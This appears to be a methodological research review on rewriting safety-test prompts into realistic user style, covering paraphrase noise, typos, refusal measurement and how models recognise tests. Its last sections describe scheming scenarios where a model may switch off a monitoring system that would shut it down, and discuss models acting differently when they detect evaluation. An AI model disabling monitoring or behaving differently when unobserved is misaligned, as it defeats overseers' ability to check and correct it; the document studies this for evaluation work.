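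Even then, the mean is a bad target. The standard deviation of ChatGPT message length was 1,192 tokens, more than eight times the mean, so a small number of very long messages, presumably with pasted documents, must account for much of the average. The median and quartiles describe ordinary messages better.

Length should also stay roughly constant while other features change. *The Wording Effect* reports experiments in which models lost more correct answers when a rewording made the problem shorter or longer than when it kept the length about the same. If a change of register also halves the length, the tester can't tell which change affected the result.

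### The construction algorithm

The procedure below combines parts that researchers have used separately. Kim and colleagues measured real requests, based their style targets on those requests, and checked the rewrites. Zhang and Yu set numerical targets and rated the results.

1. Measure both ends. Compute the six features for a sample of the target traffic and for version 0.
2. For each prompt, write down the request, the facts, the risk, the difficulty and the scoring rule. Replace numbers and names with placeholders, to be filled in again after rewriting.
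3. Set target values for every version. If feature j has the value aⱼ in version 0 and bⱼ in the target traffic, a chain that moves all features together in k equal steps uses tᵢⱼ = aⱼ + (i/k)(bⱼ − aⱼ) for version i. A chain that moves one feature at a time takes that feature from aⱼ to bⱼ, in one step or several, and holds the others still.
4. Have a language model write several candidates for the next version. Give it the current version, the list from step 2, the target values and a few real messages as examples of style.
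5. Compare each candidate with version 0 and reject those that fail the meaning check.
6. From the candidates that remain, keep the one nearest to the target values.
7. If no candidate passes, try again or write the version by hand. If that also fails, remove the prompt from every version, so that all versions contain the same set of prompts.

The values aⱼ and bⱼ don't have to be averages. One way to preserve the variety of real messages is to match lengths by rank, so that a prompt longer than 30% of the source prompts gets a target length longer than 30% of the real messages. A prompt with many facts may not fit within its target length, in which case keeping the facts should take priority.

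For step 6, "nearest" needs a definition that puts different features on one scale. A simple choice is the candidate c with the smallest value of

d(c) = Σⱼ ((fⱼ(c) − tᵢⱼ)/sⱼ)²,

where fⱼ(c) is the candidate's value for feature j and sⱼ is the standard deviation of that feature in the target traffic, or a more robust measure of spread if a few extreme messages dominate. Without this division, a difference of ten words would swamp a difference of one point in formality.

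Xiong and colleagues kept the most realistic candidate, which makes sense for a single rewrite meant to be as realistic as possible. In a chain, this would make the steps uneven, since the first rewrite might already be more realistic than the one planned for version 4. Selecting for realism also favors rewrites that remove whatever made the prompt a test. In a comment below the post on scheming scenarios, its author reports that a judge model stopped identifying the scenarios as tests when the rewriter no longer had to keep the conflict they were built around. It is better to select candidates without the realism score and use it afterwards as a measurement.

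The rewriter can work from version 0 each time or from the previous version, as in step 4. Working from version 0 prevents errors from accumulating, but neighbouring versions will differ in many accidental word choices. This adds paraphrase noise, which means changes in the results caused by the rewording itself rather than by movement toward the target traffic. Working from the previous version keeps neighbours close, but a mistake in version 2 carries over into version 3. The list of fixed items and the comparison with version 0 are meant to limit such errors.

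Step 7 can leave a biased set of prompts. Kim and colleagues dropped 848 of their 1,229 problems, mostly because those problems lacked some type of information that the design required. One model solved 54% of the problems they kept and 63% of those they dropped, so the selection had made the benchmark harder. A safety tester should check for such bias by comparing the model's refusal rates at version 0 on the kept and dropped prompts.

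### A harmless prompt in six versions

The following prompt and its rewrites are invented for illustration. The imagined target traffic consists of short, casual, first-person messages, most without incidental context. The scoring rule requires the correct verdict ("yes") and the correct total (1.35kg).

Version 0, the source prompt:

> Scenario: A customer intends to send three jars of jam by post. Each jar weighs 400g and the empty box weighs 150g. The maximum permitted weight for the parcel is 1.5kg.
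>
> Question: Determine whether the parcel complies with the limit and state its total weight.

Version 1, without labels or separate paragraphs:

> A customer intends to send three jars of jam by post. Each jar weighs 400g and the empty box weighs 150g. The maximum permitted weight for the parcel is 1.5kg. Determine whether the parcel complies with the limit and state its total weight.

Version 2, in the first person:

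> I intend to send three jars of jam by post. Each jar weighs 400g and the empty box weighs 150g. The maximum permitted weight for my parcel is 1.5kg. Determine whether my parcel complies with the limit and state its total weight.

Version 3, less formal:

> I want to post three jars of jam. Each jar is 400g and the box is 150g when it's empty. The most my parcel can weigh is 1.5kg. Tell me if it's within the limit and what it weighs in total.

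Version 4, shorter:

> I'm posting three jars of jam, 400g each, empty box 150g. Limit 1.5kg. Tell me if it's within that and the total weight.

Version 5, with typos and no capitals:

> im posting three jars of jam, 400g each, empty box 150g. limit 1.5kg. tell me if its within that and the total wieght

| Version | Feature moved | Labels | Person | Formality (1–5) | Words | Misspelled words | Incidental details |
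|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 | third | 5 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | layout and labels | 0 | third | 5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | grammatical person | 0 | first | 5 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | formality | 0 | first | 3 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | length | 0 | first | 2 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | typos and casing | 0 | first | 2 | 23 | 3 | 0 |

The formality ratings, like the prompts, are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. The step to version 4 was supposed to change only the length, but cutting 18 words turned full sentences into fragments and also lowered the formality. The tester could accept this and report it, or look for a candidate that is short but grammatical. Version 2 is less natural than either of its neighbours in at least one respect, because hardly anyone would write "I intend to" or "Determine whether my parcel complies" to a chatbot.

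### One feature at a time or all together

Changing one feature per step makes a change in behaviour easier to attribute, but the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a model refuses 80% of prompts at version 0, 78% without labels, 80% with typos, and 65% with both changes. If the tester removes the labels first, the chain shows a 13-point drop when the typos are added, but if the typos come first, it shows a 15-point drop when the labels are removed. The interaction between the two changes is (65 − 78) − (80 − 80) = −13 points, which the tester can calculate only after running all four combinations.

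Running every combination quickly becomes impractical. Six features, each changed or unchanged, give 64 combinations, and the six changes can be made in 720 orders. Kim and colleagues instead removed types of information from the bug reports in one fixed order, found that the desired behaviour mattered most, and then tested its effect alongside several other selections of information. The estimated benefit was positive in each. A safety tester could do the same with whichever style feature appears to cause the largest change. The tester could also split the prompts at random and apply the changes to the two halves in opposite orders, although each half would then give a less precise estimate.

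Changing all the features together makes the intermediate versions more believable, because these features are linked in real messages. Someone who skips capitals probably also skips "I would be grateful". Mismatched features can look strange, as in *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness*, a LessWrong post whose rewritten maths problems combine a student's slang with perfectly typeset formulas. With a joint chain, testers can't attribute a drop to any one feature. A joint chain suits testers who want to know whether behaviour is still changing as the prompts approach the target.

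Schmidtová and colleagues used a small grid, which falls between the two. To imitate lazy users, they combined two levels of informality with ten levels of misspelling, for 20 combinations per prompt. They also put different kinds of error on a common scale by measuring how far each altered prompt was from the original, either in shared sequences of letters or in a numerical representation of its meaning. This allows a fair comparison between, for example, typos and slang. But this distance can't replace the target values in the algorithm, because a prompt can move far from the original without getting closer to the way people write.

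### Cumulative drift

If a reviewer compares each version only with the one before it, small changes in meaning can add up until the last version is no longer equivalent to the first. A parcel limit of "1.5kg" could become "about 1.5kg", then "1.5kg or so but they're not strict", then "it can't be too heavy". A tolerant reviewer might pass each change, but the last version no longer has a definite answer.

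Something like this happened to the scheming scenarios, which barely worked as tests after three to five rounds of rewriting. Errors that the reviewer overlooks also accumulate. If 2% of the rewrites at each step contain an unnoticed change in meaning, and these errors are independent, about 18% of the prompts will contain at least one after ten steps.

Every version therefore needs a comparison with version 0, which shows the reviewer the whole accumulated change. Comparing it with the previous version is still useful for confirming that only the intended feature changed.

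Language models need this supervision even for light edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays and found that the meaning shifted significantly even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". Human revisions were smaller and more varied, while the models' revisions all moved the essays in a similar direction, toward prose unlike any of the human essays. The rewrites in a chain go the opposite way, from polished to casual, so the amount of drift may differ. But a model that tends to make the same kinds of edits could still change every prompt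 in the set in the same unintended way.

### Ways to check the meaning

Manual audit is the most direct check, but it takes a lot of work. With 300 prompts and five rewrites of each, a single reviewer must compare 1,500 rewrites with version 0. Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 of their final rewrites by hand, using a language model's notes on what had changed. Even so, their printed example, about Emily, changes the model's role. A reviewer who asks only whether the intent is the same could easily approve that change. It is safer to check each of the five fixed items separately, before anyone has seen how the model behaved on the rewrites.

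Judge models are cheaper than human raters but harder to trust to catch the rare faulty rewrites. Kim and colleagues had two people rate 100 rewrites and compared the agreed ratings with those of GPT-5.6 Terra. The model's accuracy was 0.99, but its macro-F1, which gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones, was 0.75. High accuracy was easy to achieve because most rewrites were good. If 2 rewrites in 100 are faulty, a judge that approves everything is right 98% of the time. A tester can learn more by breaking some rewrites on purpose, for example by dropping a condition or changing who acts, and counting how many the judge catches. Automatic similarity scores are not a good replacement for a judge. Xiong and colleagues rejected them because they considered them unreliable for prompts that resemble tests.

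Control questions with known answers give the meaning check a clearer standard. In *The Wording Effect*, the checking model decides whether a reader who never saw the original would arrive at the same answer. By this standard, "half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" can't replace "8 days". The check depends on the model's judgement, which nobody has compared with human judgement. One problem in the paper states that the third of four books is 5mm thinner than the second. A rewording that passed the check instead asks how much thinner it is, and the model under test replied that it had too little information. The paper abridges the rewording, so the full version may include the measurements, but reviewers should look for stated facts that have turned into questions.

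The final answer alone may not reveal a missing fact. If a rewrite of the jam prompt left out the box, the parcel would weigh 1.2kg and the verdict would still be "yes", so only the total would reveal the omission. Most safety prompts have no single correct answer, so their control questions have to be about the prompt itself, such as who is going to act, what they want, and which quantities and limits apply. Someone who has seen only the rewrite answers these questions, and the tester compares the answers with those for version 0.

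A tester can also put ordinary questions with known answers through the same chain of rewrites and measure the model's accuracy. *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness* uses accuracy on the maths problems as this kind of control. Steady accuracy is good evidence that the rewriting left the questions intact. If accuracy falls, the rewrites may have damaged the questions, or the model may be sensitive to casual wording, which is the effect under study. If human readers still answer the rewritten questions correctly and the model doesn't, wording is the more likely cause.

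## How far benchmark scores move when questions are reworded

Paraphrase noise, the change in results that comes from rewording alone, occurs at every step of a chain. A tester needs to know how large it is before attributing a change in results to style. The best measurements come from tests of knowledge and reasoning, where each answer is right or wrong, and there is much less evidence about refusals.

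### Paraphrased multiple-choice questions

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question and kept the answer options in their original order, so that a model's preference for, say, the first option couldn't explain a changed answer. On average, models gave more than one answer across the original and its five paraphrases for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

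Among the larger models, consistency was positively correlated with accuracy (0.79), but among models with up to 15 billion parameters the correlation was negative (−0.51). Consistent answers aren't always a good sign, because a model that always picks the first option or refuses every request is also perfectly consistent.

Lunardi and colleagues made 1,000 mixed versions of each test by randomly picking one of the six wordings for each question. They then compared each model's score on the original questions with the middle half of its scores on the mixed versions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the original score was above that range for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one. The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, stayed above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is reassuring for someone choosing between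 models, but a safety tester usually needs the rate itself, which did change.

The size of the change is harder to determine because the paper gives no average loss. The count of 28 models is little help in estimating it, because even a small loss could put a model above the range. The MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so the random choices of wording nearly cancel out. If a fifth of the questions had an even chance of being answered correctly, the middle half of the mixed scores would span only about a quarter of a point. A model's original score could then be above that range even if rewording lowered its score by only a few tenths of a point.

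The cause of the losses is also uncertain. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the published questions were in the models' training data, so models do better on the original wording. More models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, which fits this explanation, but with only six benchmarks the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. The losses could also come from paraphrases that damaged the question. The number of distinct answers a model gives can never fall as wordings are added, and faulty paraphrases would raise it too, yet the researchers took its rise as a sign of good paraphrases.

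Either explanation matters for a chain of rewrites. Rewriting version 0 into version 1 removes wording the model may have memorised, so a change in score at that step could have nothing to do with style.

### Why the best and worst cases lie so far apart

*The Wording Effect* reports much larger score changes. It covers eight open models, each tested on 500 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics), with an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem. The worst-case score counts a problem as correct only if the model answers every wording correctly, while the best-case score requires one correct answer. The gap between the two averaged 74.7 percentage points. Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, scored 93.4% on the published GSM8K problems, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

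Phi-4's 38.2% is the share of problems it answered correctly under every wording. A single failure excludes a problem, and the wording that causes the failure may differ from one problem to the next. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering any wording of any problem correctly, independently of the others. Its average score is 95% regardless of the number of wordings, but its worst-case score with m wordings is 0.95ᵐ, which is 77% for five wordings and 36% for twenty. Its best-case score, 1 − 0.05ᵐ, is almost 100% in both cases. Real errors cluster on certain problems, so this example doesn't estimate Phi-4's average, which the paper doesn't give. But it shows that a model can have a worst-case score near 38% even when a typical rewording barely lowers its score.

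Across all models and benchmarks, answers to 67.2% of problems changed from right to wrong or wrong to right under at least one rewording. Testing one randomly chosen rewording identified 30% of those problems, testing five identified 74%, and testing ten identified 93%. A single rewording flipped the result on about 20% of all problems (0.30 × 67.2%). That 20% is the most useful figure for a chain, because each step gives the model one new wording.

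Some of those flips would probably have happened without any rewording. *The Wording Effect* ran each wording once at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the likeliest next word. This removes deliberate randomness but not all variation. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) also had five small open models always choose the likeliest word. When they asked identical questions twice, 7.5% of the answers still flipped between right and wrong. The computer processes questions in batches, and tiny numerical differences between runs can change which word the model chooses. The two studies used different models and software, so we can't subtract 7.5 from 20, but this instability could account for a sizeable part of the flips. It also widens the gap between best and worst case, since one accidental error in twenty runs counts as a failure.

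Paraphrase noise depends partly on the kind of rewording. In *The Wording Effect*, adding whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. The same kinds of rewording tended to do the most damage across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. A tester who uses only one kind of rewording could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate paraphrase noise.

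### The mean shift and the share of items that flip

At each step, a tester needs both the mean shift, which is the change in the overall score, and the share of items that flip, which shows how much individual results depend on the wording. If b is the share of items that go from right to wrong and f is the share that go from wrong to right, the mean shift is f − b and the share that flips is f + b. Flips in opposite directions cancel in the overall score, so it can stay the same even when many items flip.

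In this invented example, a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions in their original wording. The table compares three possible results of a second run.

| Text in the second run | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | New score | Mean shift | Items flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | 4 | 4 | 70 | 0 | 8 |
| Rewording in test style | 10 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Rewording in user style | 17 | 7 | 60 | −10 | 24 |

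The test-style rewording flips a fifth of the items but leaves the score at 70. The user-style rewording flips only four more items but lowers the score by ten points because most of the flips are in that direction. A tester who looked only at the score would miss the effect of the test-style rewording, and one who counted only flips would see little difference between the two.

Safety tests record whether a model refused or complied, rather than whether it answered correctly. The refusal rate can stay at 70% even if the model now helps with ten requests it used to refuse, as long as it also refuses ten it used to help with. If the ten it now helps with are the most dangerous, the model has become less safe.

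The starting set has to include questions the model gets wrong as well as ones it gets right, so that the score can rise or fall. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* begins with questions that each model answers correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. That is reasonable for tracing the effects of typos inside a model, but it exaggerates the loss. In the invented example, keeping only the 70 questions answered correctly would give 94% accuracy on a repeat run with the same text and 86% after the test-style rewording, although neither lowers the score on the full set. Rewriting only the prompts that a model refused at version 0 would create the same false decline in refusals.

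A high starting score also limits the possible gains. *The Wording Effect* finds that strong models lose far more problems to rewording than they gain, and that this imbalance has a 0.98 correlation with the starting score. Much of this is arithmetic, since Phi-4, for example, could gain at most 6.6 points on GSM8K but lose up to 93.4, and testing many rewordings of each problem gave it many chances to lose. The imbalance is therefore not evidence that the average rewording harms strong models.

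### Typos

Large numbers of typing errors lower accuracy in every study that has tested for this, but the effect of a realistic number is less clear. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a 2014 finding that about a quarter of the words in real text messages have nonstandard spellings. Many of these are presumably deliberate, such as "u" for "you", so the rate of accidental errors is probably lower. People may also write differently to a chatbot.

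*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages, using typos that imitated human slips such as hitting a neighbouring key. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score fell from just over 50% to about 45% on a reading test, but hardly changed on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With seven typos for every ten words, their score on mathematics fell from about 40% to 27%. These are averages over languages, and scores generally fell less in widely used languages such as English.

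In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same typo generator on English questions. GPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on the original MMLU questions, and 84.9%, 83.9% and 80.8% with one, four and seven typos per ten words. Its score fell much more on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer. Seven typos per ten words cut that score from 78.4% to 52.9%, perhaps partly because the typos garbled the requirements that the scoring program checked.

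Hu and colleagues found that their small models' accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell by 30 to 40 points on GSM8K once every word had one. Several errors in the same word did more harm than the same number spread across different words. Replacing a letter with a random one lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 when the replacement was a neighbouring key. The difference is small, but it agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who also found that models perform better with human-like typos than with random ones.

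Models that reason before answering may lose less accuracy to typos. Qwen3-8B lost 1.8 points to neighbouring-key errors with reasoning on and 6.8 with it off, but this result comes from one small model and 164 questions. The English results suggest that typos at a realistic rate lower a capable model's accuracy by a point or two, which is easy to confuse with paraphrase noise.

More errors don't always mean a lower score. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that as they inserted more spaces inside words, models first became worse at locating information in a text, then improved. On a mathematics task, the same pattern appeared for Gemini 3.0 Flash but not for stronger models. No other study cited here reports such a curve for typos, but if refusals followed one, comparing only the first and last versions of a prompt could miss the dip.

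### Informal and non-native English

Hu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite questions as casual speech, with false starts, long run-on sentences and fillers such as "um". This lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points on average, and a more careful spoken style lowered it by about half as much. Deleting the fillers from the casual version didn't restore accuracy. Removing capitals and punctuation from the original questions lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points on GSM8K and hardly at all on multiple-choice science questions.

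Sentence structure seems to matter more. One problem states that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks. In the run-on version, Llama-3.1-8B applied that limit to two DVDs combined instead of to each one, though its arithmetic was otherwise correct. The researchers examined 20 questions that the model got right in their original wording but wrong when they were reworded as casual speech. In 11 of them, the model had misread or dropped a fact, and in five it had lost track of the final question. In another three, the rewrite itself had changed the meaning.

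Informal wording doesn't always cause this drop in scores. Casual phrasing made no significant difference to the email assistants in *Lost in the Request*, and Kim and colleagues found almost no effect when they rewrote coding problems in the style of real requests. Rambling transcripts are also quite different from short typed messages.

Non-native English produced larger losses, but the evidence is weaker. Liu and colleagues rewrote questions to imitate beginners from eight language backgrounds, and GPT-5.2 lost between 12 and 17 points on MMLU, far more than it lost to the heaviest typos. They don't report checking that the rewritten questions still had the same answers, so damaged questions may explain part of the loss. Adding up the effects of separate steps may also be misleading. On MT-Bench, a multi-turn conversation test, typos and non-native grammar together lowered GPT-5.2's score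 by more than the sum of their separate effects.

In the translation experiments of Schmidtová and colleagues, the choice among clean starting prompts affected the results more than most realistic user errors did. The errors also changed what the models did. Often the translation itself was no worse, but the model corrected the user's errors or explained the text word by word. In a safety test, a scoring rule could misclassify such a digression as a refusal.

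### Rewording and refusals

Few experiments isolate the effect of typos or slang on refusals, although suitable prompts exist. According to *PsychoSafe* (2026), SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, includes versions with slang, uncommon dialects and misspellings.

There is better evidence that refusals are sensitive to paraphrase. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 harmless prompts from tests of excessive refusal and generated five variants of each, some by changing the register. Models accepted some wordings and refused close paraphrases, and the overall refusal rate didn't show how inconsistent a model was. However, the study compares each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted prompts in the whole collection, so it doesn't measure how often rewording a request changes the decision on it.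 Some variants also softened or hardened keywords, which may change how dangerous a request appears.

Vocabulary may have a large effect on refusal rates. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines real prompts from a cyber-defence competition in which every participant had permission to do the work. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of comparable prompts without them. The words were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a tester who makes a prompt less formal should check whether the rewrite adds or removes such words, because replacing "exploit" with "get into" might change the refusal rate more than the casual tone does.

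Apparent flips can also come from the judge model that scores the answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that judges agreed almost perfectly on excessive refusals (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance in borderline answers (0.356). The style of the rewritten prompt might also sway a judge that sees it. The tester can reduce this risk by showing the judge the version 0 prompt beside every answer, and by having a second judge score the answers that appear to have flipped.

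### A control that stays in test style

To separate the effect of style from the effect of rewording alone, the tester needs a control that rewords the same prompts but keeps the style of a test. The language model that writes the user-style version should also write the control, with the same instructions about facts and meaning, but with the target values for formality, layout and the other features set to those of version 0. For example, "Determine whether the parcel complies with the limit" could become "Establish whether the parcel is within the permitted weight". The control goes through the same meaning check as the user-style version. The tester also runs version 0 twice to measure how much the results vary when the prompts stay the same.

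Let p₀, p_c and p_u be the refusal rates on version 0, the test-style control and the user-style version. The part of the change that the tester can attribute to style is

(p_u − p₀) − (p_c − p₀) = p_u − p_c.

Suppose the rates are 80% on version 0, 76% on the control and 68% on the user-style version. The total drop is 12 points, but 4 of them also occur in the control, where the style doesn't change, which leaves 8. Those 8 points are the difference between the control and the user-style version, so they don't depend on the version 0 result or on any advantage from having memorised the published wording. The same comparison works for flips. If 20% of items flip under the control and 24% under the user-style version, most of those flips are not evidence of an effect of style.

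The control should change the text about as much as the user-style version does. Hu and colleagues found that the share of a question's original tokens that survived a change had a correlation of 0.79 with the effect on accuracy across 18 kinds of change, so the tester could match the two versions on that share. They should also match in length where possible, so a step that shortens the prompt needs a control that is equally short but still formal. Because some rewordings lower scores much more than others, it is better to write several controls and several user-style versions and average the results within each group.

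Typos need a different control because a formal paraphrase doesn't damage any words. Hu and colleagues' random letter replacements are a closer match, since they disturb the text about as much as real typos do but don't look like human mistakes. If random and realistic errors change the refusal rate equally, the likely cause is damage to the words rather than similarity to real users' writing.

Version 5 in a chain has been rewritten five times, so a control rewritten only once will understate the noise from rewriting. The fairest control is a parallel chain rewritten the same number of times but kept in test style. With k steps, this requires 2k + 1 sets of prompts instead of k + 1. To reduce the number of model runs, evaluators can write the whole control chain but run the model only on its last version and on those just before and after the step where behaviour changed most.

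## How rewriting changes a model's recognition of tests

A tester can also use a chain of rewrites to check whether the model stops recognising the test. Recognition is harder to measure than refusal, because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers ask the model, read its reasoning or probe its activations, and these methods can give different results for the same model.

### Asking the model

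The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a prompt or a finished conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Souly and colleagues did this by adding a user message after a completed task. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no should reveal smaller changes between versions of a prompt.

The main objection is that asking a model whether it is being evaluated gives it good reason to think it is, because users hardly ever ask a chatbot that. Suppose a model assumes that 1 message in 1,000 is a test, then sees a prompt with features 100 times as common in tests as in real use. It should put the probability of a test at about 9%. If the question makes it assume that tests and real messages are equally common, the same features should raise the probability to 99%.

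Asking a model about a conversation seems to make it more likely to label the conversation as a test. In a comparison of methods on 976 conversations, half from benchmarks and half from real use, four of the five models labeled most of the real conversations as tests when asked directly whether they were. A question about what the user really wanted did not mention tests, but in early trials that question alone still led models to label about a quarter of the conversations as tests.

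Using real traffic as a control group mostly resolves the objection. Let h be the share of test prompts that the model calls tests, and f the share of real messages that it calls tests. Asking the question may raise both rates, but h − f still shows whether the model can tell the two groups apart. If h is 90% and f is 80%, the difference is only 10 points. For a chain of rewrites, the tester asks the same question about every version and about the real messages, then checks whether the rate for the versions approaches f.

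The control group can't show whether the model would have thought of a test without being asked. Its prompts also have to cover similar subjects to the test prompts, or the model may only be separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations. The model tended to pick harmful conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, as tests. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) accounts for this with a control group of 30 real sessions, 10 of which contain misbehaviour by the model.

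### Comparing a test with a real conversation

Kissane and colleagues prefer a realism score based on pairs, because a single rating is hard to interpret without knowing how well calibrated the model is. A judge model compares a test conversation with a real one and picks the more realistic of the two. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test. A win rate of 50% means the judge does no better than guessing, and 0% means it spots the test every time.

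Some real conversations look more like tests than others, so 50% isn't always the right target. *Probing agent overeagerness* starts its tests from real sessions and compares each test's win rate with that of the session it continues. A tester with a chain of rewrites could similarly score a second sample of real messages the same way as the rewrites and use that sample's win rate as the target.

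The order of presentation can affect win rates a lot. In an experiment with ten simulated and ten real conversations, Sonnet 4.5 gave the simulated ones a win rate 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second, while for Claude Opus 4.5 the difference was 7 to 9 points. Showing each pair in both orders removes this bias from the average. Even then, Sonnet 4.5 gave the simulated conversations win rates of 28% to 45%, although it had rated each of them below every real conversation when it saw them one at a time. A win rate near 30% from this judge is therefore weaker evidence of realism than it seems.

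### Reading the stated reasoning

Some models mention in their written reasoning that the situation may be a test. They do this without being asked, so the objection to asking them doesn't apply. In simulated research tasks, Souly and colleagues found such remarks from Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on and 26.5% with it off, when only the visible output could contain them. For a preview version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%.

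A model can recognise a test without writing that it does, so these rates are probably too low. In the comparison on 976 conversations, the method of reading the reasoning classed almost every conversation as real, including those from benchmarks. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats stated suspicion as a lower bound on recognition, and the ability to tell tests from real use when prompted as closer to an upper bound.

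Ahlqvist and colleagues could read full reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only summaries from Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 sometimes provided neither. A lower recognition rate for GPT-5.5 may be partly due to there being less reasoning to read.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as recognising a test. A model has recognised one only if it suspects that the scenario itself is artificial. If the scenario states that high scorers won't be deployed, and the model wonders whether to score lower, it is only reasoning about the scenario. The model running Souly and colleagues' tests could go back and try a different message whenever the tested model became suspicious, so they counted suspicion in three ways: in the last attempt, in any attempt, and as an average over all attempts.

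### Probing the activations

A probe can detect whether a model recognizes a test without anyone asking the model or the model mentioning it in writing. It can also produce a continuous realism score, which Xiong and colleagues used to choose their rewrites. The main objection is that a probe can respond to a prompt's layout, as Devbunova's did when it classified real messages as tests after they were laid out like benchmark questions.

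Devbunova also tried to fix this with a new training set that had both benchmark-style and casual prompts in the test group and in the real group, so that layout no longer indicated which group a prompt belonged to. The share of reformatted real messages that the probe misclassified as tests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. This is encouraging, but the casual "test" prompts were all opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, and the probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

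Neither probe is much use for the safety tests that a chain would rewrite. When Devbunova ran them on AdvBench and HarmBench, both classified every prompt as real use. On a chain of harmful requests, either probe would therefore classify 0% of prompts as tests at version 0, and rewriting could not lower that figure. A tester would need to train the probe on safety prompts and on real messages about similar subjects.

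Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared several such measures across 37 open models. Of 15 correlations between pairs of measures, only one was statistically significant. How well a model classified conversations when asked was almost unrelated to how well a probe could separate tests from real use in its activations (a correlation of −0.11). A drop in one measure of recognition along a chain of rewrites may therefore not appear in the others.

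Nayan and colleagues took 400 questions that ask a model whether a text comes from testing or from deployment, and had a language model rewrite the texts at several levels. The mildest level, a neutral paraphrase, lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average. The loss was significant in 13 of 36 models, while accuracy rose in others. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model from Google, fell from 57.5% to 33.8% under rewriting, which is worse than guessing. But a probe trained on the original texts still separated test texts from deployment texts almost perfectly after every level of rewriting, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen test text a higher test score than a randomly chosen deployment text.

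Nayan and colleagues conclude that rewriting made the models' answers worse but left the internal signal intact. That may be right, but the probe could also have been detecting subject matter, which paraphrasing doesn't change. Either way, neutral paraphrasing alone made the answers worse, so a chain of rewrites needs the test-style control when measuring recognition as much as when measuring refusal rates.

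### Scheming scenarios and homework problems

Two small experiments in disguising tests by rewriting them had opposite results. The first used scenarios from Apollo Research that test for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. In a typical scenario, the model has a goal, finds a memo showing that the company's managers want something else, and learns that a monitoring system will shut it down if it doesn't comply. The test is whether the model, which has access to the file that configures the monitoring, switches the monitoring off.

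Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the probability that each scenario was a test and gave its reasons. An editing model used these reasons to rewrite the scenario, removing the details that made it look like a test while keeping the conflict between the goals and the information about the monitoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored the rewritten scenario.

| Texts | Stated probability of a test |
|---|---|
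| Original scenarios | 0.90–0.98 |
| After 3 to 5 rounds of basic rewriting | 0.90–0.98 |
| After two rounds with all the extra edits combined | 0.80–0.90 |
| After 4 or 5 rounds with the extra edits | about 0.75–0.80 |
| Real prompts given to AI agents | mostly 0.10–0.35 |

The extra edits included the added length and background material described earlier. By the fourth or fifth round, the scenarios no longer worked as tests, so the best result for usable scenarios is 0.80–0.90, which is still far above the range for real prompts.

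*Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness* used 290 competition mathematics problems as tests: 30 from AIME, 60 from HMMT and 200 from OlympMath. According to the author, all came out after Sonnet 4.5's knowledge cutoff, so Sonnet was less likely to recognise them from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote them as messages from a student asking for homework help. The author then asked Sonnet 4.5 whether each text came from a test, and averaged over five phrasings of the question because the results depended heavily on the phrasing. Sonnet could hardly tell the rewritten problems from conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared.

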